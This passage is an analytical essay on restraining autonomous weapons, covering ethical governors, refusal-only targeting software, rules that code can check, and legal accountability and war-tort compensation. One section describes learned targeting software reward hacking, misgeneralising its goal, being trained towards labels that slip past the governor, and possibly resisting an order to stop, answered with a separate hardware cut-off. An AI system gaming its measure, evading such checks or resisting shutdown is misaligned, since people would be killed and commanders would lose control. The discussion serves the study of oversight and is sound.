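Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the software reports a certainty of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.9, the estimated cost of firing falls from 10 to 1. A robot with an L of 20 would then fire, although waiting would cost only 4. Enemies who learn that robots hesitate may attack them more often. If this raises the chance of losing the robot from 0.2 to 0.8, the break-even value of L drops from 50 to 12.5.

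The calculation leaves out the risk that a hostile target will escape and kill somebody else. That risk can be a good reason to fire, but designers should enter it separately, because a general figure for the robot's value could obscure it by mixing it with the robot's cost and future attacks.

Arkin's governor offers a better solution than choosing the right L. Engineers could add a prohibition on firing at an uncertain target merely to save the robot, as police rules already imply. The governor checks prohibitions before it weighs anything, so the robot's price could not override this one. A commander could still order the robot to fire to protect people.

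Some critics would object even to a robot that always waited long enough and made no mistakes, because they consider autonomous weapons evil in themselves. *Robots and Respect* reviews two rounds of argument between Arkin and his opponents, and finds the case for this objection weaker than critics have sometimes claimed but still strong enough to support a ban.

### Machines that target only machines

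John Canning, an engineer with the U.S. Navy, suggested avoiding the hardest identification problems. "Let machines target other machines," he wrote, "and let men target men." Under his proposal, as The Register reported in 2007, robots could destroy enemy weapons on their own but would need a human operator's permission to attack people. He hoped they could disarm an enemy without killing him, perhaps by using non-lethal means to persuade a soldier to drop his weapon and then destroying it.

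Canning's rule works best when the target is unoccupied, such as an incoming drone. It is much less plausible for a rifle, since a robot that fires at a rifle in somebody's hands is firing at the person. A tank falls somewhere in between. The rule at least lets the crew save themselves by getting out, as would the Red Cross proposal on autonomous weapons.

A ban on targeting people does not protect them when the machine misidentifies its target. Canning's rule would have let the Patriot in Kuwait fire at the British Tornado without human approval, because its software had classified the crewed aircraft as a missile. The rule therefore also needs to require that the robot have good evidence that the object is empty or that any crew are enemies.

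### Software that only refuses

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, proposed MinAI, a much smaller system than Arkin's governor. A human orders the attack, and the software can only block it, which it does if it detects a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected place, or a sign of surrender. Its constraints are few and fixed in the code, so it has much less to interpret than a governor.

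This seems the most practical of the proposals, because it can only block attacks that people have ordered, not start new ones. If the software fails to detect a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. If it detects one that isn't there, the army loses a chance to attack. However, officers might check less carefully if they relied on the software to catch their mistakes.

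An army could also add such software to weapons it already has. Galliott, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argues that fear of speculative AI has held back improvements to current weapons. At Minab, for example, a missile or its planning software could have checked the aim point against a current public map of schools, instead of the military's own records, and blocked the strike.

Enemies can exploit a weapon that will not fire on protected targets. They could paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry, which is illegal but easy. The army might then want an override, and officers under pressure might come to use it routinely. Requiring a second officer's consent and a written reason for each override would help prevent this.

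Commanders may also dislike a weapon that might not carry out an order. An American court recently accepted the Pentagon's concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". But MinAI would block only what the armed force had chosen to forbid, and officers could test what it blocks before a war.

Galliott and Scholz include beacons among the signs of surrender. A radio beacon is far easier for a machine to recognise than a gesture, but it would help only soldiers who had one. Ruslan Anitin had no beacon when the Ukrainian drones found him and could only raise his hands.

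### Which rules code can check

Some restraints are easy to code because they depend on something a machine can measure. A time limit needs a clock, as a mine's self-destruct timer does. Other restraints need a measurable substitute, such as raised hands for surrender or a number of deaths for excessive harm.

| Rule | What the code checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside an area | Position | Jamming, or a badly drawn boundary |
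| Stop after a set time | A clock | A faulty timer |
| Make no more than a set number of attacks | A counter | Other weapons keep separate counts |
| Avoid protected sites | Distance from a mapped site, or a visible symbol | An old map, or a hidden or false symbol |
| Spare people who surrender | Raised hands, a white flag or a beacon | A wounded man, a trick, or an unforeseen gesture |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Predicted deaths against a permitted number | A bad prediction, or a number set too high |

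Only the last two rules need judgement during the attack, although somebody has to choose the numbers in the first three well. UNODA gives Arkin's own account of why ethical rules are hard to code. Their terms are abstract, and their conditions mean different things in different contexts. Even when a rule clearly applies, the action it requires may be vague. Two rules can also conflict, and proportionality has all four of these problems.

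Surrender is easier to define but hard to recognise. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports the objection that autonomous weapons cannot detect the subtle cues that distinguish an active fighter from one who is surrendering, unconscious or wounded. Even a detector that recognised 95 per cent of surrenders would have a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one if twenty soldiers surrendered one after another.

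Designers can choose substitutes whose errors make the robot hold fire. A weapon could treat anyone who is lying still, has no visible weapon or is moving slowly towards it as possibly surrendering. It would spare some people who meant to keep fighting. An army could accept such a crude and generous rule for a robot with no troops nearby.

The choice of substitute also affects whom the weapon will attack. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, points out that it is difficult to encode a "thing" as a target when the commander does not know exactly where or when the weapon will use force. The group does not think existing law gives straightforward answers about such systems.

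Good people also sometimes refuse to do what the law allows. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells Paul Scharre's story of an Afghan girl who herded goats around his sniper team and radioed the team's position to the Taliban. The soldiers did not shoot her, although she was putting them in danger and the law might have allowed it. A governor programmed only with the law of war might have permitted the shot. Engineers who know the story can add a prohibition against attacking children, but the robot must then estimate ages from a distance, and there will be other cases the engineers haven't heard about.

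Devitt suggests a more general safeguard that code could check. Suppose a drone normally identifies targets using its camera, operator confirmation and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only the camera, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw. The program could compare the number of sources still working with a minimum. That minimum should be higher than one, because the count would not detect false data fed into a source by an enemy.

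### Writing the rules of engagement in advance

An army that wanted a governor would have to put its rules of engagement into a form a machine can use. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would decide beforehand what a machine may do, with experts and without time pressure. They could watch it in a simulation, slowed down for a fast weapon or sped up for a slow patrol, so that they could follow its choices. The directive would connect with the rules of engagement and show who was responsible for them.

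This is better than asking a supervisor to understand a missile attack in a few seconds. But Devitt proposes only the method and leaves its legal and ethical content to others. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a doctor at the bedside can interpret a patient's directive that does not fit the circumstances, while an autonomous weapon out of contact has nobody to do that. Its directive therefore needs a default for cases it does not cover. The default in Arkin's governor is not to fire unless an obligation applies.

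In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced its ASIMOV programme to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. Such benchmarks could show an army that a governor handles convoys in open country well but crowds badly. As with the test trials for Directive 3000.09, a good score would hold only for situations like those in the test.

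### When part of the system learns

Arkin's rules are hand-written, and an engineer can read them. The parts of a modern weapon that recognise targets usually learn from examples, and engineers cannot inspect what they have learned in the same way. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) warn of several ways learned software can depart from what its designers wanted.

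In reward hacking, a system scores well on a measure without achieving the goal behind it. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that must reduce enemy activity and is judged by how much gunfire decreases. It starts attacking building sites and fireworks because they are noisy. In goal misgeneralisation, a system that did well in training pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings. Their example is a surveillance drone that should track enemy movements but follows aid convoys instead.

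These military cases are invented, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it would. The basic problem has occurred in real software. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

A governor might not catch such a failure. If the learned software confidently labelled a building site as an enemy gun position, the governor might find no violated prohibition. The problem could be worse if engineers trained the whole weapon by rewarding successful attacks, because training might then favour labels that got past the governor. The team that trains the recognition software should therefore reward it only for correct identification, and another team should test it on images that were not used in training.

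Even software that learned the right task can become less accurate during a war. Colijn and Podar point out that soldiers may change their uniforms and that a long conflict changes the places where a weapon operates. Testing before deployment cannot detect this decline, so an army would have to keep checking samples of recent identifications and withdraw the weapon when its accuracy fell.

Colijn and Podar go too far when they conclude that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons at all. They worry, for example, that a learning system might resist an order to stop. But engineers can put the clock, the area limit and the attack counter in a separate circuit, which the learned software cannot change and which cuts power to the weapon's trigger when a limit is reached. The circuit cannot detect whether a man is surrendering, but it will stop the weapon after twenty minutes.

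## Fisher's proposal and liability rules: putting a cost on the person who orders

Arkin's "guilt" is a number, and nobody feels it. In 1981 Roger Fisher, an American law professor known for his work on negotiation, proposed a way to make a president feel something before ordering a nuclear attack.

A young officer follows the American president with a case containing the codes for launching nuclear weapons. Fisher suggested putting the code in a capsule beside a volunteer's heart instead. The volunteer would carry a butcher knife and accompany the president, who could get the code only by killing him "with his own hands". *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints the passage from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Roger Fisher in The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 1981* (Farber, 2017) includes an opening line that Wellerstein omits, where Fisher says he was dealing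 with "the problem of distancing". Fisher imagined a president at a staff meeting approving "SIOP Plan One" without thinking about what the words meant.

Fisher wanted the president to look at the volunteer and realise "what an innocent death is", but the proposal would not have put the president himself in any danger. In the mid-1980s, the physicist Owen Chamberlain came closer to restoring personal risk by suggesting that the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower each send a relative to live in the other. A leader who launched an attack might then kill his own grandchild. Wellerstein compares the problem Chamberlain wanted to solve to gambling with someone else's money, because a leader with a bunker may survive a war that kills most of his country's people.

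By Fisher's account, his friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that he might never push the button. Their objection has some force, because deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the president would retaliate, and an enemy might doubt that he could stab a young man he knew. The volunteer would also die whether or not the launch was justified. Fisher could answer that thinking only in code names already distorts a president's judgement.

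As a restraint, though, the design is very thorough. The one person who can stop the attack must bear the burden himself, before the missiles leave. He can't pass it to a subordinate, and no court has to enforce it. A less gruesome substitute would have to achieve the same things in other ways.

### When there is no one to look at

No army could find a volunteer for each of a thousand targets a day. Without killing a volunteer, it could still make the officer who approves a strike look at recent pictures of the people in the building and, afterwards, at pictures of what the bomb did. He would then at least have more than the name and score that Lavender's users worked from. It is less certain that this would restrain him. The Ukrainian pilots who watched Ruslan Anitin beg decided to spare him, but American drone crews in Afghanistan also watched people closely and still mistook them for insurgents.

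Commanders switch on an autonomous weapon before it has found its target, so they often have no victim to look at. Most proposals therefore threaten somebody with a penalty after the attack, such as a ruined career, a prison sentence or financial liability.

A hypothetical accident can show how they differ. A commander activates a weapon for an hour to attack armoured troop carriers on a road outside a town. The software classifies a bus as a troop carrier, and the weapon destroys it, killing thirty passengers.

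### A name on the order

The simplest rule would require a named officer to sign for the attack. If the software only proposed the bus as a target, he would see the evidence before signing and could refuse. For an autonomous weapon, he would sign for the whole hour. He could not have recognised the bus, but he could have checked the timetable, chosen an emptier road or asked whether anyone had tested the software on buses. His signature should cover those precautions, because he had the power to take them.

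According to Devitt, a person is morally responsible for a decision only if they are free to make it, have the knowledge and ability to make it, and can reasonably foresee its consequences. A lieutenant who signs because his colonel wants the weapon running in five minutes meets few of these conditions. Devitt recommends rehearsing with the system beforehand. Without this preparation, a person's signature mainly helps investigators identify whom to blame. Rehearsal matters most for a swarm of weapons acting at once, because no signatory could follow them in real time.

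A signature also costs nothing by itself. An officer who wonders how carefully to check a target faces something like

Expected personal cost = q × p × C

where q is the chance that the target is wrong, p is the chance that somebody discovers the mistake and punishes him for it, and C is how bad the punishment would be for him. Suppose one target in ten is wrong and losing his rank would be as bad as 2,000 hours of extra work. If he thinks one mistake in a hundred leads to punishment, it is worth his while to spend up to two hours on a check that would catch any error. If he thinks it is one in a thousand, he should stop after twelve minutes. Few officers do this sum, but an army that never investigates its strikes can't make up for it with a frightening penalty. In Fisher's scheme the president pays with certainty, and he pays even if he is right.

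Some experimental evidence suggests that people check a machine more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that volunteers using an automated aid missed fewer problems and followed wrong advice less often if they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier study by the same group, telling professional pilots in a flight simulator that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

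These experiments studied flying rather than killing, and the pilots' results suggest that putting someone's name on a form may not make them feel responsible. Fear of blame can also make people too cautious, as it apparently did when officers in Afghanistan tightened McChrystal's limits on air strikes.

### Sparrow's gap

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be nobody to fairly blame for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. The programmer could not predict what the machine would do, and may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose badly. The commander switched it on but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought it unethical to use such weapons in war unless someone could be responsible for their decisions. His argument concerned machines with sophisticated artificial intelligence, and he regarded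 the autonomous weapons of the time as similar to other long-range weapons.

Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that accountability matters because punishment is meant to deter the offender and anyone else who hears about it, and because it gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned. The organisation found that neither criminal nor civil law guaranteed adequate accountability for the people involved in using fully autonomous weapons.

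Heller, a law professor who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, thinks critics exaggerate the gap. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he points out that an autonomous weapon is still a weapon, so a commander who uses one to destroy a bus on purpose is as guilty as if he had used a rifle. He may also be guilty if he knows the weapon will almost certainly hit civilians. Customary law sometimes requires only that he knew it might and took the risk anyway, but the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, generally requires intent and knowledge.

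Critics answer that too many people are involved for a court to find the guilty one, since programmers, weapons reviewers, buyers, operators and commanders can all blame each other. Heller replies that this may make a conviction more likely, because a court needs only one person with a guilty mind. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it may not have known about the flaw, but a programmer who had tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That may be harder than he suggests, because aiding normally means helping somebody else commit a crime, and the officer has not committed one. A prosecutor might have to argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer.

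Heller accepts that nobody is guilty if nobody could have foreseen the error, but he says the same is true of human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. A bombardier is not a criminal if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a village. Autonomous weapons are therefore worse in this respect only if they make such errors more often than people do.

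Heller seems right about criminal law, but his reply also shows how little that law can do here. Criminal law doesn't punish most honest mistakes, but a soldier's own danger gives him a reason to avoid them, because walking up to the wrong house can kill him whatever he believed. A soldier who hits an ambulance by mistake may escape prison, but he will probably remember it. If a machine hits a bus an hour after its commander switched it on, the commander might not hear about it.

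The law can also make it safer for a programmer not to know about a flaw in his software. If he tests it on buses and finds that it mistakes them for troop carriers, that knowledge could be used to convict him. Some courts might hold it against him if he deliberately avoided the test, but simply failing to think of it would not make him a war criminal.

### What commanders should have known

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Heller explains that this applies to a commander whose soldier misuses an autonomous weapon, just as it would for a mortar. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known about the crime and did nothing. A civilian superior, such as an executive in charge of programmers, is liable if he consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crime. Prosecutors need not name the guilty subordinate.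 In the case of Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough to show that the subordinate belonged to a group under the commander's control.

This rule puts the threat of punishment on someone who can replace crews, order tests and slow the pace of attacks. It also makes it harder to leave all the blame with a junior operator. But it requires a crime by a subordinate, so it doesn't apply to the bus case if everyone made an honest mistake.

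Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, adds that a commander may be unable to stop a weapon that reacts faster than he does, and that it is unclear when he has been warned. If one weapon hits a bus on Monday, it is sensible to treat the commander of another with the same software as knowing of the risk on Tuesday, because copies of one program are likely to share a flaw. Heller makes a similar point about operators, who could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon that had already behaved unpredictably. On this view, most of the gap concerns the first accident, which is reassuring only if somebody works out what happened and tells the other units.

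What people knew before the attack on the bus would change the result as follows.

| What people knew | Who might face criminal punishment | Who would pay under war torts |
|---|---|---|
| The commander wanted to hit the bus | The commander | The state |
| A programmer knew of the flaw and hid it | Perhaps the programmer | The state |
| The commander knew of an earlier accident and changed nothing | The commander, where recklessness is enough | The state |
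| Nobody foresaw the error | Probably nobody | The state, at least under the wider version |

Some lawyers would fill the last row by punishing negligence. Geoffrey Corn's "procurement responsibility", as Crootof describes it, would hold the officials who buy and review a weapon responsible for failures they should have foreseen. An official who had accepted the bus-hunting software without asking for a test on buses could then be punished. This would remove the reward for not testing, and it would punish the people who can prevent the error most easily. But the punishment may come too late to deter them, because the official might have retired years before the war, as could easily have happened with Patriot.

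There is a loose precedent from 1921, when a German court convicted a captain of causing death through "culpable negligence" after he passed on what he wrongly took to be an order to kill enemy wounded. Crootof points out that a court today would probably treat this as an intentional crime. She dislikes making negligence a war crime, because criminal law is meant to forbid conduct altogether, while negligence involves weighing a precaution's benefits against its burdens. She also worries that after a terrible accident the public will demand punishment and courts will stretch criminal law to provide it.

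That danger is greatest for the people nearest the weapon, such as the officer an Army board wanted reprimanded after the second Patriot shooting. An army could discipline careless officials by taking away their rank or their authority to buy weapons, without calling them war criminals. It should start with the people who accepted the weapon and set its limits, and discipline the operator only if he ignored something he could see.

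### War torts

Crootof proposed in 2016 that a state should owe compensation for a "war tort" when its autonomous weapon seriously violates international humanitarian law, even if no individual was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as injury in a car accident. The passengers' families would not have to find the programmer who made the mistake or show what the commander knew.

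She calls for strict liability, under which taking reasonable care is no defence. Under a negligence rule, an army that tested its weapon properly could use it on many unnecessary missions and owe nothing for the accidents. Strict liability would make it pay for each accident, giving it a reason to use the weapon less often as well as more carefully. Courts have long applied similar rules to people who keep dangerous animals. A state would still have a defence if it could prove that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

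A state must already make full reparation for violations of the law of war by its forces, and Crootof sees no reason to treat the actions of their weapons differently. In practice, states often avoid admitting that they have such a duty. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction and settled in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It never admitted fault or publicly punished anyone in the Navy.

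The settlement came nearly eight years after the attack, so the captain could not have had it in mind when he fired. It also cost the United States little. The payment came to somewhat more than $200,000 per person killed, and the total equalled roughly two hours of American defence spending. At $200,000 each, compensation for the thirty passengers on the bus would be $6 million. If a weapon destroyed one such bus in every thousand missions, liability would add an average of $6,000 to the cost of a mission, much less than the price of a typical guided missile. An army might reasonably decide to pay and leave the weapon unchanged. Compensation would have to be many times higher to change that decision, though even a modest sum would help the families.

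The bus example shows another weakness in the 2016 version, which covers only violations of the law. An attack based on an honest mistake may be lawful if the attacker took all feasible precautions, so the state could argue that it owed nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts. That would make claims much simpler, but states would be much less likely to agree to it because they would owe money for every lawful strike that killed a civilian.

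Enforcement is the biggest difficulty with either version. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction as generally compulsory, and China, France, Russia and the United States did not. Crootof suggests a special tribunal with independent representatives who could bring cases on behalf of victims, so that poor families would not have to sue a government by themselves. She thinks states might accept such a tribunal more readily than general jurisdiction because it would cover only autonomous weapons.

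She also points to payments that states already make voluntarily. Between 2001 and early 2007 the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and the families of the dead in Afghanistan and Iraq. This shows that an army can pay without admitting a crime. But the amount was about half of what the United States paid in compensation for one airliner, and a government that decides for itself when to pay is not much restrained.

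### Making the cost reach the decision

A state can prevent accidents better than anyone else because it chooses the designers, the tests and the missions. But a state can't feel worry or remorse, and its treasury pays long after the officers involved have moved on. War torts protect a junior operator from bearing the whole cost of an accident, but they also protect his commander.

*Judgment, liability and the risks of riskless warfare* (2016) argues that autonomous weapons could comply with the law and that courts could fairly hold people responsible for them, even criminally. But states have little incentive to enforce such rules when their own soldiers are safe and the people at risk are foreign civilians. Public scrutiny may be the only effective way to press states to enforce them.

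Some evidence suggests the public would care. Heller cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries, which found that people supported military action less when more foreign civilians died. Describing the victims in less human terms, or saying they belonged to another religion, did not weaken this effect much. But survey respondents are told how many people died, while voters may never hear about people killed on a bus in another country.

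Armies could also take compensation out of the budget of the command that activated the weapon, and publish each payment with the name of the officer who authorized its use. If the weapon hit a civilian bus, the commander would have less money for fuel, spare parts or flying hours. He would have a reason to ask about buses before the next mission and to refuse a weapon nobody had tested on them. But he would also have a reason to report the passengers as soldiers, so somebody outside his command would have to count the civilian dead.
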